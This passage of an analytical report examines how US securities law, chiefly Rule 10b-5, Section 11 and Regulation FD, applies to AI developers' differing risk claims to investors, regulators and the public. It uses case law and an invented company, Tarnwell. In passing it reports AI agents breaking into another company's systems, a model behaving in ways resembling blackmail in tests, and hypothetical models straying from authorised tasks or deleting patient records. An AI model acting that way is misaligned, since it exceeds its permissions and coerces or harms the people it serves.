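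A developer's response to a discovered mismatch also helps show whether it was an honest mistake, and this evidence arrives sooner. A company that made an honest mistake can quickly correct it for every audience that heard the original claim. If it corrects only the version that the critic read, an innocent explanation becomes less plausible.

### Danger as advertising

Some critics think warnings about AI are a form of promotion, because a company that says its product might destroy the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes this argument about extinction warnings. The timing has added to the suspicion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, observed that within two weeks both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models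 and filed to go public.

The more careful critics accept that a company's warnings can be sincere and still serve its commercial interests. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report on a discussion among TechCrunch editors, quotes Kirsten Korosec's view that many executives and researchers may be sincerely worried. She thinks their stories of models escaping their limits still display the models' ability, and that in the current market a more dangerous model may even raise a company's valuation.

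Others see a political benefit in calls for caution. In Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI và thúc đẩy kiểm soát*, a Vietnamese report, the analyst Harrison Rolfes suggests that such calls can win over investors before a share sale and help large developers against smaller rivals. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for AI standards, thinks the companies want to write the audit criteria and choose the evaluators themselves, and says they are not asking for more government oversight.

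In the two-audience model, the accusation is that a developer loses less than 4 when the regulator believes its claim of dangerous power. If investors reward that claim and governments do little about it, a developer will make it whether or not it is true, so nobody can learn anything from it.

One reply is that warnings can be expensive, as Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1. Some people have also made personal sacrifices to give them. The TechCrunch editor Anthony Ha distinguished executives from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic because he thought leading AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Coxon had given up his job to say so and was no longer promoting anyone's product.

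Another TechCrunch editor, Sean O'Kane, replied that the recent incidents do not look like carefully packaged publicity. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI seemed to have lost control of its models. That is bad publicity for a company that wants customers to trust those models with their files, although the models' ability to break in might still impress an investor.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclosed less about risks than about capabilities, and that good capability results helped them sell. If danger were reliably good advertising, we would expect developers to be eager to publish evidence of it too. The gap suggests that developers are more comfortable with vague talk of enormous danger than with a specific account of what their current model does wrong. A warning that includes a test result, a date and a named model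 is therefore more credible than a general one, because it gives customers a reason to hesitate and critics something to check.

Even if critics are right that risk warnings serve as advertising, this explains only why a company might be happy to issue them, and a warning that helps sell shares can still be true.

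## Misstatement law for investors

If a claim that helps sell shares is false, US law may let the buyers recover their losses. They usually sue under Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. It bars half-truths and any "untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. The rule covers essays, press statements and private presentations as well as filings, so what a developer tells one audience about a model can become evidence in a lawsuit brought by another.

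### What investors have to prove

A private claim under Rule 10b-5 has six elements. The table applies them to Tarnwell, the invented company whose chief executive told shareholders that its model had "passed all our internal safety tests" when it had failed one in April.

| Element | What investors must show | Tarnwell |
|---|---|---|
| Material misstatement or half-truth | The claim was false or misleading, and a reasonable investor would have cared | The model failed a test that decided whether Tarnwell could release it |
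| Scienter | The speaker intended to deceive or was reckless | Had the chief executive seen the April results? |
| Connection with trading | The claim could be expected to influence investors | Shareholders are the audience for an earnings call |
| Reliance | Investors acted on the claim | For a widely traded share, the market price can stand in for proof |
| Economic loss | Investors lost money | The shares fell after they bought |
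| Loss causation | The hidden truth caused the loss | The shares fell because the test results came out, not because sales were weak |

Private investors can sue only if they bought or sold the security. The SEC can also bring a case, and it does not have to prove reliance or loss.

Scienter is often the hardest element to prove. Under a 1995 statute, investors must allege facts that create a "strong inference" of it, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. The same statute usually prevents investors from demanding internal documents until a judge has let the case proceed, so they have to build their complaint from former employees' accounts, press reports and public records. This makes a company's statements to other audiences especially useful.

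Rule 10b-5 applies to any security, including shares in private companies such as OpenAI. Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, never listed on an exchange, but in March 2018 the SEC accused it, its founder Elizabeth Holmes and its former president Ramesh Balwani of raising more than $700 million by fraud. According to the SEC, they told investors that Theranos's portable analyser could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, when it could run only a small number and the company did most of its testing on other companies' machines. The SEC also alleged that Holmes told investors Theranos did not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while the FDA was telling the company that it did.

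Theranos and Holmes settled with the SEC without admitting the allegations. Prosecutors then brought criminal charges under a different law, the wire fraud statute. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, perhaps because she had pitched to investors in person and reached patients mostly through advertising. Another jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both groups.

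Investors in a private company also generally have to show that they themselves relied on the false claim, because there is no public share price from which a court could presume reliance.

### Stricter rules for an S-1

A developer that lists on an exchange takes on a second kind of liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued under a false or misleading registration statement can sue without proving scienter, and usually without proving that they read the statement. The company can defend itself by showing that a buyer knew the truth or that something else caused the loss, but an honest mistake is no defense. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care.

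Section 12 lets buyers in a public offering sue the seller over a misleading prospectus or spoken pitch. Again, buyers need not prove scienter. The seller must prove that it did not know about the falsehood and could not reasonably have discovered it.

Suppose a developer's S-1 overstates a safety result because of a careful team's spreadsheet error, and the company sells its shares at $50. The price falls to $35 when the company corrects the figure, then to $30 because of an unrelated chip shortage. A buyer who sells at $30 can claim $20 a share under Section 11, which the company can cut to $15 by proving that the shortage caused the last $5 of the fall. The same buyer would get nothing under Rule 10b-5, because nobody lied or was reckless.

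Section 11 covers only shares that a buyer can trace to the faulty registration statement. Tracing is easy while the newly issued shares are the only ones trading. Once employees and early backers start selling older, unregistered shares, a buyer on the exchange usually cannot tell which kind she has. The Supreme Court confirmed the tracing requirement in 2023, in a case against the software company Slack. In March 2026, a federal appeals court applied it against investors in Barclays securities, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026).

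Forecasts in an S-1 also have less legal protection than later ones. Since 1995 a "safe harbour" has shielded listed companies from most private lawsuits over predictions if they attach specific warnings or if investors cannot prove the speaker knew the prediction was false. It excludes initial public offerings and companies that do not yet file regular reports with the SEC. It therefore did not cover Anthropic's statement to investors in November that it could "imminently" reach its threshold for drastic, AI-driven acceleration, or OpenAI's private forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027. Courts may still use an older doctrine to excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings, but the exclusion gives a company an honest reason to be more cautious about the future in its S-1 than its chief executive is in an essay.

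### Vague praise, opinions, silence and hypothetical risks

Companies in these cases often defend a claim as puffery, and courts respond by asking whether anyone could check it. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) describes a case against Upstart, a lender that uses AI to assess borrowers. The court ruled that calling the model a "fairly magical thing" was too vague to be false. But it let investors sue over the claim that the model had a "significant advantage" over traditional models based on credit scores, because that claim was specific enough to verify.

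Under this test, a court hearing an investor's suit would probably treat Amodei's remark that AI was advancing "drastically faster" as puffery. Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development probably would not count as puffery, because the company tied "leads" to a published scale.

Investors have a harder time challenging a company's statements of opinion than its statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), a pharmacy company had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued over some of them. The Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that contradict what a reasonable investor would assume. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it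 believes its conduct is lawful when it knows the federal government disagrees.

A developer that told investors "we believe our safeguards are adequate" could therefore face liability if a regulator had told it they were inadequate. Internal dissent is weaker evidence that such a statement was misleading. The Court thought that a company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved the practice, and a court might treat a single safety researcher's concerns the same way.

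A company that says nothing is usually safe under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misstatements. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this part covers half-truths but not "pure omissions". A child who ate a whole cake and admits only to having had dessert tells a half-truth, in the Court's example, while a child who doesn't mention the cake makes a pure omission. A developer that publishes nothing about a failed test also makes a pure omission. Under Section 11, however, a company can be liable for leaving out of its registration statement something that SEC rules required it to include.

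The last doctrine concerns warnings that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2018 Google discovered that a software bug had exposed user data on its social network, Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue because the warnings described only risks that had not yet come about. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. In 2023 the same court ruled similarly on Facebook, now Meta, which had warned that other companies might misuse its users' data after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

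In May 2026 an appeals court in New York limited this argument. Investors had accused the clothing retailer Gap of warning that it might misjudge demand when it already had. Cornerstone Research reports that the court refused to treat every such warning as misleading. Every clothing retailer sometimes misjudges demand, so no reasonable investor would have taken the warning to mean that Gap had not. The court contrasted this kind of risk with more "discrete" or "event-driven" risks.

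A break-in by a model into another company's computers is a discrete event, so once it has happened, a developer would be unwise to describe it only as a possibility. Anthropic avoided this mistake by citing recent incidents in its S-1. Its statement that models could behave in ways "resembling blackmail" is more open to challenge, because Claude Opus 4 had already behaved that way in tests. But Anthropic had published those results in a system card, and courts judge whether a statement is material against the "total mix" of information available to investors. A developer that has been candid with the public therefore has a better defence against shareholder claims.

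### Cruise

*Shamoon v. GM* shows how a court evaluated one company's technical claims. Investors in General Motors (GM), the parent of the driverless-car company Cruise, sued over Cruise's account of the October 2023 accident and earlier claims about the technology. When the judge issued her March 2025 opinion (FindLaw, *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*), she had to assume that the investors' allegations were true because of the stage the case had reached.

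The judge dismissed most of the claims about "fully driverless" cars. The investors alleged that remote staff stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles, but GM had consistently explained that the phrase meant there was no safety driver in the car, and Cruise had disclosed that it used remote operators. She treated an executive's claim that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop" differently because investors could reasonably take it to mean that no human was involved anywhere.

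The opinion shows that the investors argued unsuccessfully that "Level 4" meant the same as "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues mistakenly attribute this argument to Cruise. The investors succeeded with a second argument, that the cars did not meet the engineering standard that defines Level 4. A Level 4 car must do all the driving within the conditions it was designed for and stop safely on its own when it cannot continue. According to the investors, remote operators took control 2–4% of the time, and cars regularly stalled in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles.

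The investors also objected to the claim that the cars were "safer than a human driver". They gave many examples of bad driving by Cruise's cars but no comparable evidence about human drivers, so the judge dismissed this part of the case. To challenge an AI developer's claim that its model is safer than rival models, investors would probably need test results for the rival models too.

The judge found a strong inference of scienter for Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its operations chief, who had allegedly received monthly reports on how often remote operators intervened. The judge did not find one for Mary Barra, GM's chief executive. She chaired Cruise's board and received regular updates, but the investors could not link her to the data on remote operators and failed stops. The "out of the loop" claim also failed on scienter, because the complaint did not show that the executive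 who made it had seen such data.

This gives senior executives at a parent company some protection if they read only summaries, which could matter at Alphabet or SpaceX. New reporting duties may reduce that protection. Pao and colleagues note that Connecticut now requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of internal reports about catastrophic risk. Investors could use those summaries to argue that the leadership knew about the risks.

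Cruise also argued that its statements to journalists about the accident had nothing to do with trading in GM's shares. The judge disagreed because the statements appeared in widely read media and analysts would have considered them when valuing GM. By the same reasoning, a press statement from xAI could support a claim by SpaceX's shareholders.

Pao and colleagues conclude that the court used reports to regulators as a benchmark for both falsity and scienter. The opinion supports the conclusion about scienter better than the one about falsity. It describes the accident statements as "undisputedly misleading", so the judge did not need the regulators' records to establish falsity. She used the records to infer intent. Cruise had told some regulators the truth while it withheld the full video from others and kept giving journalists the incomplete story, and she saw no legitimate reason for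 doing so.

In February 2026 the judge dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers, according to Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement from GM's lawyers. She decided that the investors had conceded that each defendant was liable only for its own statements. The case against Cruise continued, and in late May the investors asked her to let them sue as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* (2026).

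### ExxonMobil's two carbon costs

A company can use two different cost figures and still win a misstatement case, as ExxonMobil did against New York. Exxon used a "proxy cost of carbon" to estimate how climate policies would affect worldwide demand for energy, and a separate greenhouse gas cost to estimate what it might have to pay for emissions from its own projects. The state's attorney general alleged that Exxon had led the public to believe the two were the same while using lower costs to plan its projects.

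New York sued Exxon under the Martin Act, a state law that requires neither scienter nor reliance, and still lost in December 2019 after a 12-day trial. One of the reports at issue, written by Exxon in 2014 to satisfy concerned shareholders, had identified the two costs as "distinct and separate metrics", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of New York v. Exxon Mobil Corp*. The state dropped two other fraud claims on the last day of the trial and called no investor who claimed to have been misled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon wins climate change lawsuit* (2019).

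The judge also found no evidence that Exxon's 2014 reports had affected the market when they came out. In the decision, which Exxon's lawyer sent to a federal appeals court (Anderson, 2020), the judge wrote that he did not mean to absolve Exxon of responsibility for climate change, but that the case was about securities fraud.

The ruling should reassure a developer that publishes two figures and explains what each one measures. Anthropic, for example, told the public that its engineers produce 8 times as much code and told investors 45 times, but it stated the baseline for each figure. An investor who missed the difference would therefore have a weak case. In the Cruise lawsuit, by contrast, the company had left out the important part of the accident when describing it to journalists.

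Exxon won another case in May 2026, when a Texas jury rejected a lawsuit by investors. Reuters' *Exxon Mobil Not Liable to Investors Over Canadian Oil Sands, Gas Assets* (2026) reports that their complaint included an allegation about carbon costs. But Latham & Watkins' *Latham Wins Complete Defense Jury Verdict for ExxonMobil* (2026) explains that the trial concerned the company's 2015 annual report, particularly its oil sands reserves and the value of its gas assets. The verdict is therefore weak evidence on whether a company may use two carbon figures.

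### Exaggerated claims about AI

The best-known enforcement cases over AI claims involve much smaller companies than the frontier developers.

| Company | What the authorities alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser | It claimed to use clients' data in its AI investment models but did not | $225,000 penalty in a March 2024 settlement |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser | It could not support its claim to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 penalty in a March 2024 settlement |
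| Presto, restaurant technology company | It claimed that its drive-through system removed the need for human order-taking, but most orders needed human help | Settlement in January 2025 with no fine |
| Nate, private shopping app | Its founder told investors that AI completed purchases, but workers abroad did almost all of them | Prosecutors and the SEC charged the founder in April 2025 |

The SEC brought the first two cases under its rules for investment advisers, and in Presto's case it alleged negligence, not intent. Nate's case is the closest of the four to Theranos, because only Nate's founder was accused of deliberate securities fraud.

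These companies allegedly lacked some or all of the AI they advertised, a charge nobody could bring against OpenAI or Google. Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, observes that many disputes have shifted from whether the AI exists to whether it meaningfully changes the economics of the business. Frontier developers are more likely to face the second kind of question, such as how much human help an "automated research intern" needs.

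Investors are filing more AI-related securities class actions. Cornerstone Research counted seven in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. The count includes disputes about chips and data centres, and only seven of the latest 15 concerned the development of AI products. Those 15 made up 13% of the main types of securities class action but accounted for 73% of the fall in market value at the end of the periods covered by the lawsuits. The fall in market value includes price drops unrelated to the alleged fraud, so it is not an estimate of what the companies might owe.

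All 15 lawsuits made claims under Section 10(b), the statute behind Rule 10b-5, and only one added a Section 11 claim. The count ends 18 days after SpaceX listed and before Anthropic did. Buyers in those offerings who believed an S-1 was false would have good reason to sue first under Section 11, because they would not have to prove what anyone at the company knew.

Few of these cases are likely to reach a jury. Three securities class actions reached one in the first half of 2026, the first to do so since 2024. In one of them, jurors found Elon Musk liable for false or misleading statements he made about the number of fake accounts on Twitter while he was buying the company. Executives can therefore be held liable for public remarks that appear in no filing.

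### Which differences investors can sue over

Tarnwell told different things to shareholders, customers, legislators and a regulator. If its shares fell once the truth came out, its shareholders could probably sue over only some of the differences.

| What Tarnwell did | Could shareholders sue? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Told an earnings call that the model "passed all our internal safety tests" | Probably | The claim is specific and false, and the confidential report would help to prove scienter |
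| Warned in a filing that models "may" stray from their tasks | Possibly | It had already happened, but the system card had published the 1.4% rate |
| Told customers that the model "operates only within authorised tasks" | Doubtful | Investors might reasonably understand "authorised" in the sales staff's sense |
| Told legislators in a private letter that testing keeps such models off the market | Probably not | The letter could not affect the share price while investors did not know about it |
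| Gave two large shareholders an accurate forecast over lunch | Not for misstatement | The forecast was true, so the problem is who received it |

If Tarnwell had instead lied to the regulator and told its shareholders the truth, the shareholders would have no misstatement claim. They would also have none if Tarnwell had told nobody about the failed test, unless some other rule required it to tell investors or its silence made another statement misleading.

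Misstatement law also mostly doesn't cover a difference in emphasis between two statements, because neither is false. Shareholders would need to show that the more optimistic statement was misleading because of something it left out, and that they lost money as a result.

People who own no shares cannot use these laws, however badly a false statement harms them. Suppose a hospital installs Tarnwell's model after reading the company's claim that it passed its tests, and the model deletes the hospital's patient records. If the share price falls on the news, investors who bought after the earnings call may recover part of their losses under Rule 10b-5, but the hospital would have to sue under some other law.

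## The ban on selective disclosure and the work a share price does

Tarnwell's shareholders could not sue over the forecast its finance chief gave two of them at lunch, because it was true. But those two could buy more shares before anyone else knew a fix was coming. The SEC adopted Regulation FD (short for "fair disclosure") in 2000 to stop companies from giving some investors this kind of head start. It comes closer than any other US rule to requiring a company to tell everyone the same thing, but it protects people who trade shares and leaves out most other audiences.

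### Who may not tell whom

The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), which introduced the rule, described companies that warned analysts and large investors about poor earnings before telling the public. Those who heard early could avoid a loss at the expense of those who did not. The SEC also worried that managers were using information to win goodwill, since an analyst who relied on private briefings had a reason not to criticise the company.

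Whether the rule applies depends on the company, the speaker, the listener and the information.

| Question | Regulation FD | Tarnwell's lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies? | Those with securities registered with the SEC or a duty to file regular reports, but not most foreign companies | Tarnwell, a US listed company |
| Who is speaking? | A director, executive, investor relations or public relations officer, or anyone else who regularly talks to investors for the company | The finance chief |
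| Who is listening? | Brokers, investment advisers, fund managers, and shareholders who seem likely to trade on the information | Two large shareholders |
| What about? | Material information that is not public | A fix that should bring a failing model within the company's limit |
| What must the company do? | Publish at the same moment if the disclosure is intentional, and promptly if it is not | Publish the forecast no later than the lunch |

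A disclosure counts as intentional if the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and non-public. If the finance chief instead lets the forecast slip while answering an unexpected question, Tarnwell has 24 hours to publish it from when a senior official realises what happened, or until the New York Stock Exchange next opens if that is later. If the official realises on Friday evening, Tarnwell can therefore wait until Monday morning.

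The company can publish by filing a form with the SEC or by any other method likely to reach investors broadly, such as a press release. An executive's social media account is a riskier choice. In 2013 the SEC accepted that companies could use social media if they had told investors where to look. In 2024 the betting company DraftKings agreed to pay $200,000 after its public relations firm used the chief executive's personal accounts to announce strong growth that the company had not yet disclosed.

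The SEC declined to define "material" with a fixed list, but it named seven kinds of information that companies should review carefully, including earnings, mergers, and new products or discoveries. A failed safety test is not among them, though it might count as a product development. Companies may also give an analyst a minor detail that completes her own analysis. For example, an investor relations officer could confirm the size of a safety team, even if a shrewd analyst can infer from it that a launch will be late.

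SEC's *Regulation FD* (2000) exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, bankers and accountants, and to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. A developer could therefore brief a large shareholder on an unreleased model after getting such an agreement, and insider trading law would then restrain the shareholder from trading on it. The rule also exempts most communications in a registered share offering, because other rules cover them. The original version exempted disclosures to credit rating agencies as well, but the current text, eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, does not.

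Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD. The rule provides that a failure to publish information does not by itself violate Rule 10b-5, so shareholders who did not receive the information cannot sue over that failure alone.

### What the rule leaves alone

The SEC's first draft of the rule would have covered disclosures to anyone outside the company. Businesses objected that this would interfere with ordinary conversations with customers, suppliers and regulators, and media organisations wanted an exemption for the press. After receiving nearly 6,000 comment letters, the SEC narrowed the rule to disclosures made to people likely to trade shares or advise others on trading.

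Tarnwell may therefore show a customer an unpublished test result, brief a journalist, or give its regulator the full figures while the public gets only a percentage. The exemption for regulators avoids subversion, in which a developer doesn't warn officials because it would have to tell everyone. But it also lets a company comply with Regulation FD while its regulator and its shareholders believe quite different things.

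A company can also comply with Regulation FD by telling nobody, because the rule applies only once a company has told someone. The European Union and Hong Kong, unlike the United States, impose a general duty on listed companies to publish price-sensitive inside information promptly, subject to exceptions, even if they have told no one.

In October, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers (2026). Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Because OpenAI is private, Regulation FD did not require it to publish the forecast or an update when growth fell behind it. Listing would not necessarily have changed this, since OpenAI could have asked those investors to sign confidentiality agreements.

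### Siebel and AT&T

The SEC has rarely had to defend the rule in court, because companies nearly always settle. *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2022), a federal judge's ruling in the AT&T case, lists earlier penalties from $25,000 to $1 million and only one previous contested lawsuit.

That lawsuit involved Siebel Systems, a software company that had paid $250,000 in 2002 to settle an earlier charge. In April 2003 its finance chief, Kenneth Goldman, met an institutional investor privately and then attended an invitation-only dinner. According to the SEC's *Siebel Systems, Inc., Kenneth A. Goldman and Mark D. Hanson*, he was positive about sales on both occasions, although the company had recently been gloomy in public. The investor had sold 108,200 Siebel shares short, betting that the price would fall. After the meeting it closed that position and bought enough shares to own 114,200. The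 next day the price rose about 8% on nearly double the usual volume.

The judge still dismissed the case in September 2005. WilmerHale's *Siebel Takes Round Two in Regulation FD Disputes with SEC* (2005) sets out the statements he compared. Siebel's chief executive had told the public he expected some deals worth more than $5 million, while Goldman said in private that some $5 million deals were in the pipeline. The SEC argued that the public statement was a forecast and the private one a fact. The judge thought both statements gave investors the same information, and he criticised the agency for examining even "the tense of verbs". He considered the rise in the share price relevant, but not enough to prove that Goldman had revealed anything material.

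Under this reasoning, a private statement breaks the rule only if it adds to, contradicts or significantly alters what the public can already learn. An AI executive who merely sounds more cheerful at a private dinner probably doesn't break it. An executive may break it by saying publicly that a model "could imminently" cross a danger threshold and privately that it will do so in March, because the date is new information.

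The SEC had much stronger evidence against AT&T. In March 2016 the company realised that weak smartphone sales would leave its quarterly revenue more than $1 billion below analysts' average estimate. It had already missed their estimates in two of the previous three quarters. Its finance chief told a public conference that the decline in equipment sales might continue, but he gave no figures for the quarter. The analysts did not cut their estimates enough for AT&T to meet them, so three investor relations staff individually called analysts at about 20 firms. The analysts lowered their forecasts, and AT&T beat the new average by 0.1%.

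Cooley PubCo (2022) explains why the judge called the evidence of materiality overwhelming. Several analysts had written down identical unpublished numbers after their calls. Since 2006, analysts' initial revenue forecasts had been more than 0.5% too high in 25 quarters, and this was the only one of those quarters in which their final forecasts were below AT&T's actual revenue. AT&T had also trained its staff never to discuss unpublished figures. The staff insisted that they had only repeated what the finance chief had said in public.

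The judge nevertheless refused to rule for the SEC without a trial. Nobody at AT&T had questioned the calls at the time, so a jury might believe that the staff had not realised they were revealing material secrets. In December 2022 the company settled for $6.25 million and the three staff paid $25,000 each, without admitting or denying the allegations. SEC (2022) called the company's penalty the largest ever in a Regulation FD case. It equalled roughly 20 minutes of AT&T's revenue in the quarter at issue, which was about $40.5 billion.

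AT&T also argued that the rule violated its right to free speech. The judge disagreed, partly because the rule makes a company publish only what it has already chosen to tell someone. That reasoning would not apply to a rule that made developers disclose information about AI risk that they had not already shared.

### What changed after 2000

Before the rule took effect, critics predicted a "chilling effect". They thought companies would tell analysts less without telling the public more, because staff would be afraid of misjudging what was material. Economists have since looked for both this effect and the intended one.

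The evidence that analysts lost a private advantage is fairly strong. Gintschel and Markov (2004) found that, after the rule, share prices moved 28% less on average when analysts published forecasts and recommendations. This suggests analysts had less private information to pass on, although the end of the technology boom could also have made investors less responsive to them.

Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010) separated the two explanations better by identifying analysts who had attended the same university as a senior official of a company they covered. Before Regulation FD, these analysts' "buy" recommendations outperformed those of analysts without such ties by about 9% a year. Afterwards the gap nearly disappeared in the United States but persisted in Britain, which had not changed its disclosure rules in the same way. A worldwide slump in technology shares is therefore unlikely to explain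 the American decline.

Credit rating agencies were initially exempt from the rule. Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005) found that share prices reacted more strongly to rating changes after the rule took effect, as we would expect if the agencies were still receiving private information that analysts no longer could.

Some investors still benefited from private access to managers after the ban. Solomon and Soltes (2015) obtained one listed company's records of its private meetings with investors and found that hedge funds traded its shares more successfully around the times they met its managers. The managers may not have broken any rule, because a skilled investor can learn from immaterial details or tone of voice. The study covers only one company, so it cannot show how common this is.

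Studies of whether companies disclosed less after the rule have produced mixed results. Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003) found that companies overall published more forward-looking statements about earnings, and saw no sign that investors were less well informed before results came out. But Wang (2007) studied companies that had apparently guided analysts in private, and found that while some began to publish their guidance, others stopped giving any. Bushee, Matsumoto and Miller (2004) found that companies that had restricted access to their conference calls became somewhat less likely to hold them, though the calls that went ahead were not noticeably less informative.

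The ban seems to have hurt small companies most. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007) estimated that small companies lost 17% of their analysts on average, while large companies gained 7%. They also found that small companies had to offer investors higher returns to raise money.

Studies of trading costs disagree about whether the market became fairer after Regulation FD. When dealers fear that a customer knows something they don't, they widen the gap between their buying and selling prices. Eleswarapu, Thompson and Venkataraman (2004) found that this cost fell around earnings announcements on the New York Stock Exchange. Sidhu, Smith and colleagues (2008) used a different measure and found that it rose by about 36% for Nasdaq shares. US exchanges also switched from pricing in fractions to cents within months of the rule, so either result is hard to attribute to Regulation FD alone.

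Frontier developers have little reason to fear losing analyst coverage, since analysts are eager to follow them. The more worrying precedent is the companies that stopped giving earnings forecasts even though investors press every listed company for them. Few investors press developers for dangerous-capability test results, so developers would find it easier to stay silent about them.

### Getting paid to catch a company out

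A listed company also faces pressure from short sellers, who can profit from exposing its false statements. An investor who discovers that a claim is untrue can borrow shares, sell them, publish the evidence and buy the shares back for less after the price falls. In September 2020 the research firm Hindenburg shorted Nikola, a maker of electric trucks, and reported that a truck in a promotional video had been rolling down a hill without power. Nikola later agreed to pay the SEC $125 million, and a jury convicted its founder of fraud, though he received a presidential pardon in 2025. Short sellers have a reason to exaggerate, but they also scrutinize a company's technical claims at no expense to regulators.

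A share price also makes it possible for thousands of investors to sue together. In the late 1970s Basic, an industrial company, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger sued because they had missed the higher price. Ordinarily each would have had to prove that she relied on the denials, and a court would have had to examine every case separately. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let them presume reliance. It reasoned that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements, so anyone who trades at that price indirectly relies on them. Since 2014 companies have been able to rebut the presumption early in a case by showing that a statement did not affect the price.

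Finally, the price provides a way to measure damages. Suppose Tarnwell's shares fall by $7 on the day its failed test becomes public, and an expert attributes $3 of that to a general fall in technology shares. If investors had bought 50 million shares at the inflated price and still held them, their loss would be about $200 million (50 million × $4). A statutory cap may reduce the damages if the price recovers within 90 days.

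OpenAI's investors have only partial substitutes for these functions.

| What a share price does | Funding rounds | Secondary sales | Prediction markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards people who detect false claims | Invited investors can offer less or stay away | Buyers can offer less, but outsiders can rarely bet against the company | Anyone allowed to trade can bet on a specific event, usually for small sums |
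| Stands in for proof of reliance | No, but an investor may be able to point to a presentation that the company gave her | No | No |
| Measures damages | Roughly, if the next round is cheaper | Roughly, because trades are few and their terms vary | No |

In a funding round, a few large investors negotiate a price after seeing information that the public cannot. They have the money and the motive to ask hard questions. But rounds may be months apart, and the headline valuation is an imperfect measure of the company's worth. OpenAI lowered its target between September and December, during a slump in AI shares, and nobody can say how much of the cut was due to OpenAI itself. New investors also often get special rights, such as being paid before others if the company fails. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) modelled such terms for 135 highly valued private companies and estimated that the reported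 valuations were 48% too high on average.

Secondary sales, in which staff and early backers sell existing shares, can provide share prices between funding rounds. OpenAI's current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion. But a company can usually decide who may sell and when, so a researcher who stops believing its safety claims may not be able to sell right away.

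Prediction markets can address a narrower question than a share price can. A contract pays $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests that traders see a chance of about 20%. Traders could bet on whether OpenAI will announce by June that a new model has crossed a particular threshold. A contract on the contents of a confidential incident report would work much less well, because nobody could find out the outcome. A contract on a global catastrophe has a different flaw, because the catastrophe might prevent the winners from collecting.

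### AI inside a larger company

Google and Meta do have share prices, but these also reflect advertising, cloud computing and much else. Suppose an AI laboratory accounts for a tenth of its parent's value, and investors learn something that makes the laboratory worth 20% less. The parent's shares would fall by only 2%, which could happen on an ordinary day for no clear reason, whereas shares in the laboratory alone would fall by 20%. A short seller would earn a tenth as much from the same discovery, and shareholders would find it harder to prove in court that the news had caused their loss.

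The Supreme Court ruled in *Basic v. Levinson* that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size relative to the company's activity as a whole. The same unreported problem might therefore be material at Anthropic but not at Alphabet.

A parent company's share price can still react strongly to AI news when investors think its main business is at stake. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after journalists noticed that an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained an error about a space telescope. Investors feared that Microsoft's rival product would take customers from Google's search engine. An error that was worse for the public but didn't affect the search business might have moved the price less.

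### Why listing does not close the gap

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer's next model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion on the day it listed, according to The Paypers. Shareholders do not have to pay a company's debts, so even if the disaster destroyed Anthropic, they would lose no more than $1.3 trillion. Their expected loss is therefore at most 1% of that, or $13 billion. The share price can reflect at most 13% of the expected harm, and other people bear the rest.

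If a company is worth *V* and a disaster would cause a larger amount of harm, *H*, the share price reflects at most *V*/*H* of the expected harm. The 1% cancels out, so this limit is the same however likely the disaster is.

| Harm | Most that shareholders can lose | Largest share of the harm in the price |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 100% |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | 26% |
| $10 trillion | $1.3 trillion | 13% |
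| $100 trillion | $1.3 trillion | 1.3% |

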